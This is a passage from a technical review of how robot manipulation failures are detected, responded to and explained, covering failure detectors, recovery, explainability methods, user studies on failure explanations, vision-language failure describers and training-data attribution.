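Schneider and colleagues marked the moment of failure by hand in each failed rollout. RAFAIL's alarms tended to come close to that moment, especially in picking and pouring, while several other detectors fired much earlier or later. This timing suggests that RAFAIL responds to the failure itself rather than to a harmless anomaly, but it also means that many alarms leave little or no time to act. For example, an alarm that sounds as the cup's contents miss the bowl can prompt a clean-up but comes too late to prevent the spill.

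Learning from successes has another problem, because many of the successful rollouts that Fan and colleagues recorded were unsafe. If engineers calibrate a detector on such rollouts, it will treat the collisions in them as normal. They could use only rollouts without harmful contact, but someone would first have to measure the contact.

### Stopping and slowing down

Stopping is the simplest response to an alarm, but it can also cause harm. An arm that stops mid-task may keep pressing against a cabinet or keep pouring. At FIPER's rates, the robot would also stop during 385 attempts that would have succeeded. None of these detectors can replace the certified stop functions that industrial safety rules require, and Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on their detector alone around people.

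A false alarm disrupts work less if the robot slows down instead of stopping. At a quarter of the speed, with equally strong braking, the arm in the earlier example stops within 6 cm instead of 35 cm. Slower motion also leaves more time to collect evidence, so a robot could slow down at a low threshold and stop at a higher one. None of the five detector studies tested such a scheme, and slow motion may fall outside the training data of a policy that learned from recordings at normal speed.

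### Retrying

A retry can still complete the task, but it relies on the policy that just failed. The recovery tests by Liu and colleagues, described earlier for OpenVLA-OFT, covered six policies. After a simple missed grasp, success ranged from 7 to 57%, depending on the policy and the set of tasks. When another object blocked the way, success ranged from 0 to 12%, and no policy succeeded in the set with the longest tasks.

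Combining these results with FIPER's gives a rough estimate of what retries could achieve. OpenVLA-OFT recovered in about 23% of situations on average. At that rate, a robot that caught 91 failures would recover from about 21 of them, but it would also interrupt 385 attempts that would have succeeded. If interruption made more than about 5% of those fail, the detector would lower the overall success rate.

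More training on recoveries doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Liu and colleagues added recorded recoveries to OpenVLA-OFT's training, it helped only slightly in the prepared failure situations, and success in ordinary rollouts fell from 97.1% to 96.6%. They suggest that a policy also has to recognise a failure as it develops. Showing the policy the first image of the rollout, so that it could compare the current scene with the original, raised recovery from 23% to 27%.

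A separate monitor can supply this missing information. *CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model once, at the start, to divide a task into stages and prepare instructions for correcting each one. When the gripper closes or opens, or shortly before, software locates the gripper, object and target in 3D and checks whether they are where they should be. If not, it sends the policy an instruction to adjust its motion or repeat the stage. The policy was trained to make these corrections in situations modelled on its own earlier failures.

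On five simulated tasks, the monitor and the practice worked much better together than separately:

| Version of π0 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 31.6% |
| With monitor only | 35.8% |
| With practice in corrections only | 40.8% |
| With both | 54.8% |

An alarm therefore helps little if the policy can't respond correctly. On a real two-armed robot, the full method raised π0's average success over four tasks from 30.8% to 50.0%, with 100 trials per task. Recovery is still difficult in harder situations, such as a dropped object or an occupied target. In a simulated test of these, with both versions of π0 trained on the same corrections, adding the monitor raised the recovery rate only from 15.8% to 21.2%.

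The geometric check was right 93.8% of the time and took 0.24 seconds, while a vision-language model doing the same job was right 71.4% of the time and took 3.4 seconds. The check is well suited to detecting missed grasps and misplaced objects, but it covers only the gripper, the object and the target, so it would not detect the robot's elbow pushing against a cabinet. Xiao and colleagues also measured completed tasks rather than damage.

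### Asking a person

A person can judge situations that no detector has learned and decide whether a part is worth saving. But people need seconds to look at a screen and understand it, so the arm has to stop or slow down first.

Operators also have limited attention. At 30 seconds per attempt, 1,200 attempts take ten hours. With 476 alarms, an operator would get one every 76 seconds on average, and four out of five would be false. An operator who answers that many false alarms may start to dismiss alarms without looking. Seligmann et al. and Rajaprakash et al. both propose human intervention as a next step, but neither group has measured how quickly people respond, how often they decide correctly, or how much damage they prevent.

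## Can explaining a prediction reveal a bad grasp before it is executed?

An uncertainty estimate indicates how far to trust a prediction, but not what the prediction depends on. In the towel experiment by Gerigk and colleagues, tests under familiar conditions didn't reveal that a policy's motion depended on the scene instead of its instruction. An engineer who could see that the motion depended on the towel would have known about the fault before the first failure. The best argument for explainability is that it can reveal when a correct prediction is made for the wrong reason.

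An explanation might also help a robot or an engineer respond to a predicted failure. Alvanpour, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Failure Mode Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning*, argue that a warning alone isn't enough to choose a correction. For example, the robot can squeeze harder if a grasp scores badly because the fingers press too weakly, but it should take another picture if the cause is that other parts hide most of the object.

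Engineers can compute a post-hoc explanation for a finished model, or build an explanation into the model's design or training. Both kinds need high fidelity, meaning that they must closely match what the model does.

### Shapley values

Shapley values are a common kind of post-hoc explanation. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. When they are used to explain a prediction, the players are the model's inputs, or features.

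Suppose a model uses two features, the torque in a finger joint and the joint's speed, to estimate the probability that a grasp will fail. The average estimate over all grasps is 40%, but for one particular grasp it is 90%. To divide the extra 50 points between the two features, software works out what the model would estimate on average if it had only some of the readings:

| Known readings | Average estimate |
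|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Torque only | 70% |
| Speed only | 50% |
| Both | 90% |

If the torque comes first, it adds 30 points and the speed then adds 20. If the speed comes first, it adds 10 and the torque adds 40. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 35 points for torque and 15 for speed. For *M* features, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

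where *f*(*S*) is the average estimate when only the features in the set *S* are known. The sum covers every set that leaves out feature *i*, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With 18 features there are 131,072 such sets for each one, so practical methods need a shortcut. Tree-SHAP gets one from the branching structure of decision trees, which are models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

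Shapley values can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose torque and speed always rise together in the recorded data, and the model uses only torque. Knowing either reading then raises the average estimate to 90%, so each feature gets 25 points, even though changing the speed alone wouldn't change the output. The values also describe the model, not the physics, so a large value for torque doesn't establish that less torque would save the grasp.

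### Predicting failures of a simulated hand

A group at the University of Louisville has applied such methods to grasp failure since 2020. Its data come from Ugo Cupcic, the chief technical architect of the Shadow Robot Company, who simulated a hand with three fingers, each with three joints. The hand grasps a ball and shakes it, and the grasp counts as stable if the distance between the ball and the palm hardly changes. Cupcic varied the hand's position around a good grasp so that about half of the attempts would fail.

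The main inputs are the torque and speed of each joint, which are useful only once the robot's fingers are on the object. A warning can therefore come before the robot drops the object, but only after the grasp has begun, which is too late to stop a finger from hitting the object as the hand approaches. Cupcic wanted to save time by grasping again. Such a warning could also keep a robot from carrying a loosely held part across a workcell.

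Alvanpour, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Post Hoc Explainable Methods for Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction*, trained two models to predict grasp failures: a single decision tree and a random forest, which averages 300 trees. Their test counts imply that the forest detected 36,564 of 54,370 failures (67%) and raised false alarms for 1,837 of 44,894 stable grasps (4%). The single tree did almost as well, detecting 66% of failures and raising false alarms for 4% of stable grasps.

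They then explained each prediction with three methods. Tree-SHAP computes Shapley values. TreeInterpreter follows a grasp's readings down each tree and credits each change in the estimate to the feature that decided the branch. LIME makes many altered copies of the readings, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results.

The three methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. For the forest, Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter typically ranked the top three features identically when the model predicted failure, but agreed less when it predicted a stable grasp. LIME's ranking had little in common with Tree-SHAP's and sometimes ran in the opposite direction. For the single tree, LIME and TreeInterpreter typically shared none of their top three features when the model predicted a stable grasp.

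These results suggest that disagreement between explanations isn't a sign of a wrong prediction. For the forest, how well Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter agreed depended on which outcome the model predicted. They agreed just as well on false alarms as on correct alarms, and equally poorly on grasps correctly predicted to be stable and on the 17,806 failures that the forest missed.

LIME's slowness would limit its use on a working robot. It took 4.7 seconds per grasp for the forest, compared with 0.08 seconds for Tree-SHAP and 0.002 for TreeInterpreter. A robot like Pickalo makes a pick every six seconds, and LIME would take up most of that time.

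### Training a model to match its explanation

Post-hoc explanations can have low fidelity because nothing in training makes the model easy to explain. Acun, Ashary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction Using A Pre-hoc Explainability Framework*, try to fix this during training. They first train a simple model that people can read, a weighted sum of the joint readings. They then train a more complex model with an extra penalty:

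$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{disagreement with the simple model}$$

Another term, omitted here, keeps the weights small. The complex model adds terms for pairs of readings, so it can represent that high torque in one finger matters only if the opposite finger is pressing weakly. The simple model serves as the explanation, and *λ* sets how strongly the complex model has to agree with it.

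Acun and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen stable grasp above a randomly chosen unstable one. They measure fidelity on the same scale, by how well the simple model's scores reproduce the complex model's predictions.

| Model | AUC | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model alone | 0.808 | Its own explanation |
| Complex model, no penalty | 0.834 | 0.753 |
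| Complex model, *λ* = 0.01 | 0.833 | 0.786 |
| Complex model, *λ* = 0.05 | 0.824 | 0.872 |
| Complex model, *λ* = 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.956 |

Acun and colleagues describe the last row as a large gain in transparency for a modest loss of accuracy. But that loss removes most of the complex model's advantage over the simple one. Out of 1,000 pairs of grasps, the complex model ranks 26 more pairs correctly than the simple model when there is no penalty, but only four more at the highest fidelity. An engineer who wants a reliable explanation could therefore use the simple model by itself and lose almost no accuracy.

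The conflict is built into the method because the complex model can do better than the simple one only where their predictions differ, and there the simple model explains a prediction that the complex one didn't make. Some compromise is possible, since the complex model keeps 16 of its 26 extra pairs with *λ* = 0.05. Whether that justifies a second model depends on how serious the consequences of a failed grasp are.

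The group's later paper, *Optimizing Local Explainability in Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction* (2025), adjusts the simple model separately for each grasp, using similar grasps from the data. The adjusted model matched the complex model's prediction for 91.7% of grasps, compared with 70.0% for LIME, and took about 0.01 seconds. For about one grasp in twelve, an operator would still read reasons for the opposite prediction.

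### A joint with two opposite explanations

Acun and colleagues identify joint 2 of the third finger as the most influential feature, but their paper contradicts itself about its effect. According to the abstract, more torque in this joint contributes "tremendously" to grasp failure. According to the results section, the same value has a strong positive influence on stability. An engineer therefore couldn't tell from the paper whether to increase or reduce the torque.

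The correct reading depends on whether a high model score means a stable grasp or a failing one. The paper codes stable grasps as 1 and unstable ones as 0, which supports the results section. However, *Optimizing Local Explainability in Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction* uses the same coding and repeats the abstract's conclusion. Alvanpour and colleagues also code stable grasps as 1, but their test counts match the data only if a "positive" case is a failure. The group therefore seems to have reversed the coding at least once, and the papers don't show which reading is correct. Cupcic's data are public, so anyone could check by comparing the torque in stable and failed grasps.

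A fidelity score can't detect this kind of mistake, because swapping the meanings of "stable" and "failing" in both models leaves their agreement unchanged. An explanation can therefore match the model almost perfectly and still lead a person to the wrong action.

The studies also disagree on which joint matters most. Alvanpour and colleagues found that torque in joint 1 of the first and third fingers had the most influence, which they consider mechanically sensible because joint 1 establishes the first contact with the object. They used different models and left out the joints' positions, so the results should differ somewhat. The torques of three fingers squeezing one ball probably rise and fall together, so different models can get much the same information from different joints. That would make the ranking a poor guide to which joint needs repair or redesign.

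All of these results come from a simulated hand holding a ball, with ideal sensors and simplified friction. They are useful for comparing explanation methods, but a factory shouldn't adjust a real gripper based on them.

### A concept layer for handing over tools

Farhad and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) tried to use an explanation as a safety measure. Their robot, a UR5e arm with two stereo cameras, picks tools off a workbench and hands them to a person. One network finds the tools, and another proposes a grasp for each. The researchers added a "concept layer" to the grasp network and recorded which of its internal features became active for which tools. The system then discards or rotates grasps depending on whether a concept is present, so that the person receives the tool in a safer position.

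The idea is attractive because the explanation can be used immediately, and no one has to read it while the robot works. The layer also needs little computation at run time because engineers work out the links between features and tools in advance.

The robot succeeded in 57 of 70 grasp attempts (81.4%). This figure excludes failures caused by the network that finds the tools, so the complete system would do worse. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 89%. Farhad and colleagues compare their result with published rates of 81% to 84% for other methods on objects with complicated shapes. One of these methods is the original version of their grasp network, which has no concept layer and scored 81%. The objects differed between studies, but the comparison gives no sign that the layer makes grasping much better or worse.

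It also doesn't measure safety, because a robot can score 100% for grasping and still present every knife blade first. A test of the layer would need to run the robot with and without it under the same conditions and count how often a blade or point faced the person. Farhad and colleagues did neither.

The layer may also fail to make the necessary distinction in some cases. The knife, file and screwdriver activated similar features, which Farhad and colleagues attribute to their similar shapes. Confusing a knife with a file does little harm when the robot only has to pick it up. In a handover it could be dangerous, because a grasp that is acceptable for a file may leave a knife's blade pointing at someone's hand.

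### Heat maps for object detectors

A camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, too many to list like joint torques, so engineers often explain image networks with heat maps, which colour each part of the image according to how much the output depends on it. *On the black-box explainability of object detection models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) presents such maps for detectors in two robot cells, one where a person shares the workspace with an arm and another where an arm assembles battery kits.

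The method that did best overall, D-RISE, covers random parts of the image, runs the detector again, and repeats this thousands of times. The importance of a pixel *x* is

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, M_i(x)$$

where $M_i(x)$ is 1 if the pixel is visible in version *i* of the image and 0 if it is covered. The score $s_i$ measures how well the detector still finds the object, and is the overlap between the new box and the original one multiplied by the detector's confidence. If the detector finds a battery whenever one corner is visible and loses it whenever that corner is covered, the corner appears bright.

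In one example, the map for a person was brightest around the head, which suggests that the detector might miss someone bending down behind a table. Clues like this make explanations worthwhile because engineers can test them with a few photographs before the robot starts work.

D-RISE is too slow to check every pick. Andres and colleagues normally used 5,000 masks, so each map takes 5,000 runs of the detector. At ten milliseconds per run, a map would take 50 seconds. Using 500 masks would reduce that to five seconds, but the maps were less accurate.

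### Do heat maps show what the model uses?

A convincing heat map can still misrepresent the model. One common check measures whether the bright area lies inside the box around the object. For individual batteries, D-RISE always placed its brightest point inside the right battery, while LIME did so 32% of the time and RISE, which D-RISE builds on, 1% of the time. Both older methods produce one map for all the batteries in an image, so they can't explain a single detection.

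This check assumes that the detector uses the right part of the image. If a detector recognised a gripper by a sticker on the wall behind it, an accurate map would highlight the sticker and score badly, while a misleading map that highlighted the gripper would score well. The check therefore gives low scores to maps that reveal the faults engineers want to find.

A deletion test measures fidelity more directly. Software covers the pixels that are brightest on the map first and records the detector's confidence, which should fall quickly if the map is accurate. Andres and colleagues noticed that the ordinary version of this test is unreliable when two people are in view. After one is covered, the confidence for "person" stays high because the detector still finds the other. Their corrected version counts only detections that overlap with the original box.

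On the corrected test, where lower is better, D-RISE scored 0.034 in the battery cell, LIME 0.084 and RISE 0.147. The scores were much closer in the shared workspace, where each image contained at most one person and one gripper: D-RISE scored 0.044, LIME 0.048 and RISE 0.065. The test is imperfect because covering pixels also creates an unfamiliar image, which may be part of the reason the detector's confidence falls.

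A randomisation test checks whether a map depends on what the model has learned, which neither of the other two checks establishes. The test replaces some or all of the trained weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects features of the image, such as the edges of objects, rather than anything the model has learned. Andres and colleagues list randomisation as one of six established categories of test, but their own evaluation covers only location and fidelity.

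D-RISE would probably pass the simplest version of this test. A detector with random weights would rarely place a box over the original object, so the scores would be close to zero and the map nearly blank. For a harder test, engineers could train one detector on images in which a sticker always accompanies the gripper and another on images without the sticker, then check whether the map highlights the sticker for the first detector only. Such testing is especially important for methods such as LIME that cover whole patches of similar colour. The patches tend to follow the outlines of objects, so the map can look sensible whatever the detector has learned.

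The small amount of data is another limitation. The shared workspace provided 18 test images, but the battery cell provided only seven images in total, so Andres and colleagues had to compute maps for all seven, with none reserved for testing. They also tried four sizes of the same detector and found no clear relationship between size and map quality.

### Amazon's readable features and a better-trained network

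Amazon's first pick predictor did not need heat maps because its engineers chose inputs that people can understand. The model, described by Li and colleagues, estimates the chance of success before the arm moves, using features such as a parcel's height and flatness. The engineers had also tried networks that work directly from images, but found it hard to work out why a particular pick had failed. With readable features, they could identify different kinds of failure and find gaps in the training data.

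Only the model's inputs are easy to interpret. The version in Amazon's fleet-wide test averaged five models with a total of 6,776 decision trees, and nobody can follow a prediction through all of them. Engineers can still measure which features matter most, but only among the features they chose. If a pick fails because of a worn suction cup, and the cup's condition isn't an input, an explanation can only attribute the prediction to height, flatness and the other inputs, which would make the pick look well justified.

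Early results also suggested that readable features were more accurate, but the neural network used for comparison had only a colour photograph of the area around the pick. It had no depth measurements and no information about which suction cups were on. On picks near the centre of a parcel, the 2023 model had an AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.570 for the network. On picks at more varied positions, the figures were 0.802 and 0.703.

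Two years later, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 343,000 warehouse scenes to fill in missing patches of colour, depth and segmentation images. They then trained it to predict the outcome of about 275,000 real picks, adding information about each pick to its input. On unpackaged items it reached an AUC of 0.906, about 0.04 higher than a model with engineered features. On parcels, for which Li and colleagues had designed their features, it reached 0.883, compared with 0.865 for the model with engineered features.

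The preparatory training accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the same network scored only 0.804 on items and did worse than the engineered features on parcels too. With 3,400 scenes of warehouse training, about 1% of the total, it scored 0.879 on items and beat the older model. The 2023 result therefore shows that readable features can beat a poorly prepared network, but it does not show that they are more accurate in general.

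On parcels, readable features now result in about 18 fewer correctly ranked pairs in every 1,000. A company might accept that if the features help its engineers find faults faster, but neither paper measures how much time they save or how much damage they prevent.

The newer network can be partly inspected. Wang and colleagues plotted which parts of the image received the most weight when the network combined the picture with the planned pick. Before training, the pattern was random. Afterwards, the weight was concentrated on the target item and the area around the pick point. This is a reasonable check that the network uses the right part of the scene, but it doesn't show what the network has learned about that part, such as whether it treats a shiny surface as a sign of a good seal or a bad one.

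### Explanation and uncertainty as alarms

A program that stops a robot automatically needs a number to compare with a threshold. An uncertainty estimate is such a number, and engineers can use past grasps to set the threshold. A heat map or a list of Shapley values needs a person to judge it, and at one pick every six seconds, nobody could review each explanation in time.

Engineers could automate the judgement, for example with a program that raises an alarm when less than a certain share of a heat map's brightness falls on the target part. The explanation would then be another failure detector, with the same need for calibration and trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. The heat maps would also have to be generated much faster than D-RISE generates them.

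An explanation is more promising as a check on the model before the robot goes into service. Uncertainty estimates are weak here because networks that share a mistake don't disagree about it. A heat map could reveal a misleading cue such as the towel from a handful of images, provided it passes the fidelity tests above and a person would recognise the cue as wrong. Engineers can then correct the training data to prevent later failures with that cause.

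Neither an uncertainty estimate nor an explanation can detect that a particular closed box is too heavy. An uncertainty estimate can at most indicate that grasps on boxes of this kind sometimes fail, which still helps because the robot can then lift the box slowly or leave it alone. An explanation would only list the visible reasons for the grasp's score.

In the Louisville results, the forest's prediction of failure is itself an alarm, and it caught 67% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 4%. Adding Shapley values to each prediction doesn't change either number. It could make the alarms more useful, but only if the explanations lead to a better response than grasping again.

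A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same grasps, set their thresholds to give the same rate of false alarms, and count the failures each one caught. None of the groups described here has done this. Li and colleagues come closest, because they list readable features and uncertainty estimates as two advantages of the same model. They report that the uncertainty estimates worked very well in "anecdotal studies", but they don't test either the features or the estimates as an alarm.

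## Do explanations given after a failure help people fix it?

When a robot drops a part or stops in the middle of a task, an explanation that is enough for the operator may be of little use to the engineer. The operator has to get the line running again within minutes, and may only need to know that the bin is empty or that the part landed 1 cm too far to the right. The engineer has to keep the failure from recurring, and so needs to know why the arm was 1 cm off. The cause might be a knocked camera or an error the policy learned from its training recordings.

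### The nearest attempt that would have worked

In *Why Did I Fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) explain a failed attempt by how it differs from the most similar attempt that would probably have succeeded.

The main example is a robot that stacks one 5 cm cube on another. A simulator dropped 20,000 cubes with random sideways offsets, drop heights and colours, and recorded which ones stayed on top. Because these values were random, a link between one of them and the outcome reflects a cause. From these records, software built a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables affect which others, with a table of probabilities. In this network, the offsets and drop height affect the outcome, but the colours don't.

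After a failure, the software looks up the attempt in the table and tries changing one variable by one step, for example from "0.6 to 1.8 cm to the right" to "within 0.6 cm of the centre". If no single change raises the predicted chance of success above 80%, it tries two changes, then three. The first change or combination that exceeds 80% gives the explanation, such as that the cube was too far to the right.

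Sometimes several explanations are equally short. In one case, the robot dropped a cube from about 5 cm, slightly off centre. Either a lower drop or a more central one would have prevented the failure, and the search order determined which one the software reported. An operator can use either answer, but an engineer who hears only about the height might never check the camera, which could have caused the off-centre drop.

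Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested the model in a laboratory, with 180 stacks on each of two robots. They compared its predicted success rates with the measured ones and report 71% agreement for one robot and 69% for the other. In a second task, dropping a tennis ball into containers, the agreement was 72%. They didn't measure what share of the explanations were correct. The largest differences in stacking came with high drops, where real cubes fell off more often than simulated ones. Many explanations would still be correct despite such errors, since a more central drop is better both in simulation and in reality, but the software could also accept a drop height that is too great for real cubes.

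As with Amazon's readable features, the explanation can name only causes that someone has put on the list.

### Using the same model to prevent failures

The search can also run before the robot lets go of the cube. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2023), in *A causal-based approach to explain, predict and prevent failures in robotic tasks*, used it to correct any placement with a predicted chance of success below 80%. In simulation, the failure rate for single stacks fell from 74% to 1.9%. For towers in which the robot adds three cubes to a base, it fell from 81% to 4.3%.

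A tower can fall because of an action several steps earlier. If the first cube is placed too far to the right, it may stay put, and the tower may fall only when the third cube lands. A model of single stacks, applied to each cube in turn, prevented 78% of tower failures, compared with 95% for a model that included all three placements.

These gains came with many unnecessary corrections. The single-stack model flagged 42% of the placements that would have succeeded. The tower model flagged 99.8% of all towers, including nearly every one that would have stood, so a simple rule to centre every cube might have done as well. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro don't report such a comparison. The simulation also carried out each correction exactly, whereas a real arm that misses by 1 cm because of a bad camera calibration may miss the corrected position by 1 cm too.

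A real robot built each of two faulty towers three times with corrections and three times without. All six uncorrected towers fell and all six corrected ones stood. The test is a useful demonstration, but far too small to confirm the 95%.

### Can people find the cause?

None of this shows that an operator would do the right thing after hearing the explanation. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested that step in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*. In an online study, 70 people who weren't robot experts chose a cause and a remedy for each failure of a simulated mobile robot that had to carry objects from a table to a kitchen counter. Each participant first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with one of four kinds of explanation or none.

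The most basic explanation included only the failed action, such as the robot being unable to find the object. A fuller one added context, such as something hiding the object from view. Two further versions also included the last successful action. Explanations with context improved people's diagnoses significantly more than no explanation or the failed action alone. The version with both context and the last successful action did best overall. Explanations helped less with choosing a remedy, though people who received context still improved more than those who received no explanation.

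Das and colleagues then trained a network to write the fullest kind of explanation and tested it with 41 people in a simulated office. Its explanations improved diagnosis about as much as hand-written ones. Hand-written explanations also helped people choose a remedy significantly better than no explanation did (*p* = 0.04), while the network's narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). The groups of 12 to 15 people were too small to establish that the two are equally good. On average, versions of the network produced exactly the right explanation 82% of the time. One error was reporting a hidden object as too far away, which could lead a person to move it closer and leave it hidden.

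*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) used a scenario closer to a factory. The researchers filmed a real robot in a laboratory mock-up of a production line, where it had to pick a screw from a bin and put it in a parts tray. An experimenter caused one of three problems. The robot either announced only that it had failed, named the step that had failed, or explained why the step would fail before attempting it. To give the third kind of message, it used small programs that constantly check assumptions, such as that the tray is within reach. Each of the 186 online participants watched three videos, each with a different problem and a different kind of message.

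| | Failure announced | Failed step named | Reason given early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause: tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust in the robot (1–7) | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

It clearly helped to give the reason, but the early messages differed from the others in both timing and content, so the study can't separate the two effects. Content probably matters more for diagnosis, since hearing earlier that "something failed" wouldn't reveal that the bin was empty. The participants also only watched videos and didn't have to refill a bin or restart a robot, so the study doesn't measure how much time a good explanation saves.

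### Trust can rise without better diagnosis

In the study by LeMasurier and colleagues, naming the failed step raised the average share of correct diagnoses by about six percentage points, and adding the reason raised it by another 28. Each addition raised trust by about 0.4 points, even though the first helped people find the fault much less than the second.

One message led people to the wrong cause. When the bin was empty, the robot reported that it could not pick a screw because it could not detect one. This was true, but 52% of the people who heard it concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to see, compared with 5% of those who got no explanation. An operator who believed this would clean the camera instead of refilling the bin.

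Much of the research on explaining robot failures is about restoring trust rather than helping people fix the failure. In an online study, *REX* (2024) found that people trusted a robot more when it repaired a problem and explained its reasoning than when it did nothing. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot strayed from a person's directions, and blaming outside factors restored trust best. A company that chose its robots' messages by trust scores might therefore end up with robots that blame their surroundings even when the surroundings are not at fault. According to a review of earlier work in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no response.

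The clearest evidence about fluent wrong explanations comes from studies of language models, not robots. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people judged a model's answers. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on fact-checking, cites earlier studies in which fluent summaries led people to wrong conclusions. It tested explanations that extracted passages from the evidence and showed how each supported the verdict. People given these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than people given no explanation.

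A robot could similarly show the operator the camera image or sensor reading behind the diagnosis. A small study in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) supports pairing such evidence with an explanation. People located and explained four recorded failures of a household robot more accurately and quickly when they had key images and a written narration than when they had only the images, or video and sensor data. A picture of the empty bin would probably have corrected the mistaken belief about hidden screws.

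### Vision-language models that describe failures

The methods above need a list of possible causes. A vision-language model can instead describe a recording of any failure in ordinary words, which would suit a factory where unexpected things go wrong. But it must first detect that a failure occurred.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested this ability on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, most of them real robot arms working at tables. The best of 13 models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5, so about one verdict in four was wrong. Models did well when they could judge the outcome from where an object had moved. On precise assembly, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, none scored above 0.60. The evidence there may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video to the part that mattered raised the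 best model's average score by only 2.3 percentage points.

Specialised training helped less than its developers' own tests suggested. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained a model on artificially generated failures and report that it helped robots complete more tasks in simulation and in reality. On FailBench, Guardian scored 0.85 on a set of recordings from its developers but only 0.63 on average. Two other specialised models classified almost every attempt as a failure, so they scored near chance on most sources.

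When the evidence was unclear, models tended to report success, which would leave the operator with no explanation. Navasardyan and colleagues examined the written reasoning of one model, Gemma 4, and found that its wrong verdicts tended to come with longer reasoning. An operator who takes a detailed answer as a sign of care would therefore tend to trust the wrong verdicts more.

FailBench doesn't score whether a model names the right cause, and tests that do are harder to interpret. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called ARMOR, developed partly at Amazon Robotics. ARMOR learns from many recordings marked only as success or failure and a few with written explanations, then revises its verdict and explanation over several rounds. Qi and colleagues report gains over earlier methods of up to 30%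 in detecting failures and up to 100% in the quality of explanations. A 100% gain means that the score doubled, which doesn't show how many explanations were correct. Another language model scored each explanation by comparing it with a reference text. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, the tests included warehouse recordings that aren't public, which makes ARMOR the method in this section closest to industrial use.

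The reference explanations used to score models can also be unreliable. GPT-4o wrote those in *RoboFAC* (2025), a data set of robot failures, after being given the type of error and the stage at which it occurred. A model can therefore score well by agreeing with GPT-4o without identifying the physical cause of the failure.

Explanations seem to be more accurate when the model can use the robot's internal records as well as the video. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model information from the robot's own modules, such as where the robot believes each object to be. In tests, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of errors in the robot's record of the situation, and it gave suitable advice for recovery 78% of the time. A vision-language model without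 this information did considerably worse on all three measures. The system ran on a laboratory robot, but no user study has yet tested whether it helps people. Modular systems such as Pickalo produce the internal records this approach uses, but end-to-end policies don't.

### Tracing a failure to its training data

An engineer can start by replaying the recording to find when the robot first went wrong. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) applied this method to 180 failures in simulation and on real robots. It attributed about a quarter of them to the model itself, most often because the model misjudged what or where something was. That narrows down the fault but doesn't show how to retrain the model.

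Influence functions go a step further by estimating which training demonstrations made a failure more likely. The direct way to find out would be to remove one demonstration, retrain the policy, measure its success rate, and repeat this for every demonstration. An influence function approximates the result without retraining. For a motion the policy made in a rollout and one step of a demonstration, it calculates

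$$I = -\,g_{\text{rollout}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_{\text{demo}}$$

Here $g_{\text{rollout}}$ is the direction of weight change that would make the motion more likely. Training on the demonstration step pushes the policy's weights in the direction opposite to $g_{\text{demo}}$, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far each push moves the weights. If *I* is positive, the demonstration step encouraged the motion.

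This alone doesn't show whether the encouragement was good or bad. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore combine it with the outcomes of *m* rollouts:

$$\Psi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i A_i$$

$R_i$ is 1 if rollout *i* succeeded and −1 if it failed. $A_i$ is the sum of *I* over all pairs of rollout and demonstration steps, divided by the length of the rollout. Suppose one demonstration has an *A* of 0.4 in each of three failed rollouts and 0.2 in one successful rollout. Its score is (0.2 − 1.2)/4 = −0.25, so removing it should help. Engineers can discard the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrain the policy, or use the scores to choose which new recordings to add.

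Agia and colleagues tested CUPID in simulation and on a laboratory arm. In one real task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up, and the policy learned only to slide. They then changed the distribution of weight inside the bin, which no camera could detect, and sliding failed every time. After they used CUPID to choose the training data, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84 to 88% of attempts. CUPID had no data on the weight either, but it could link the failures to the sliding demonstrations.

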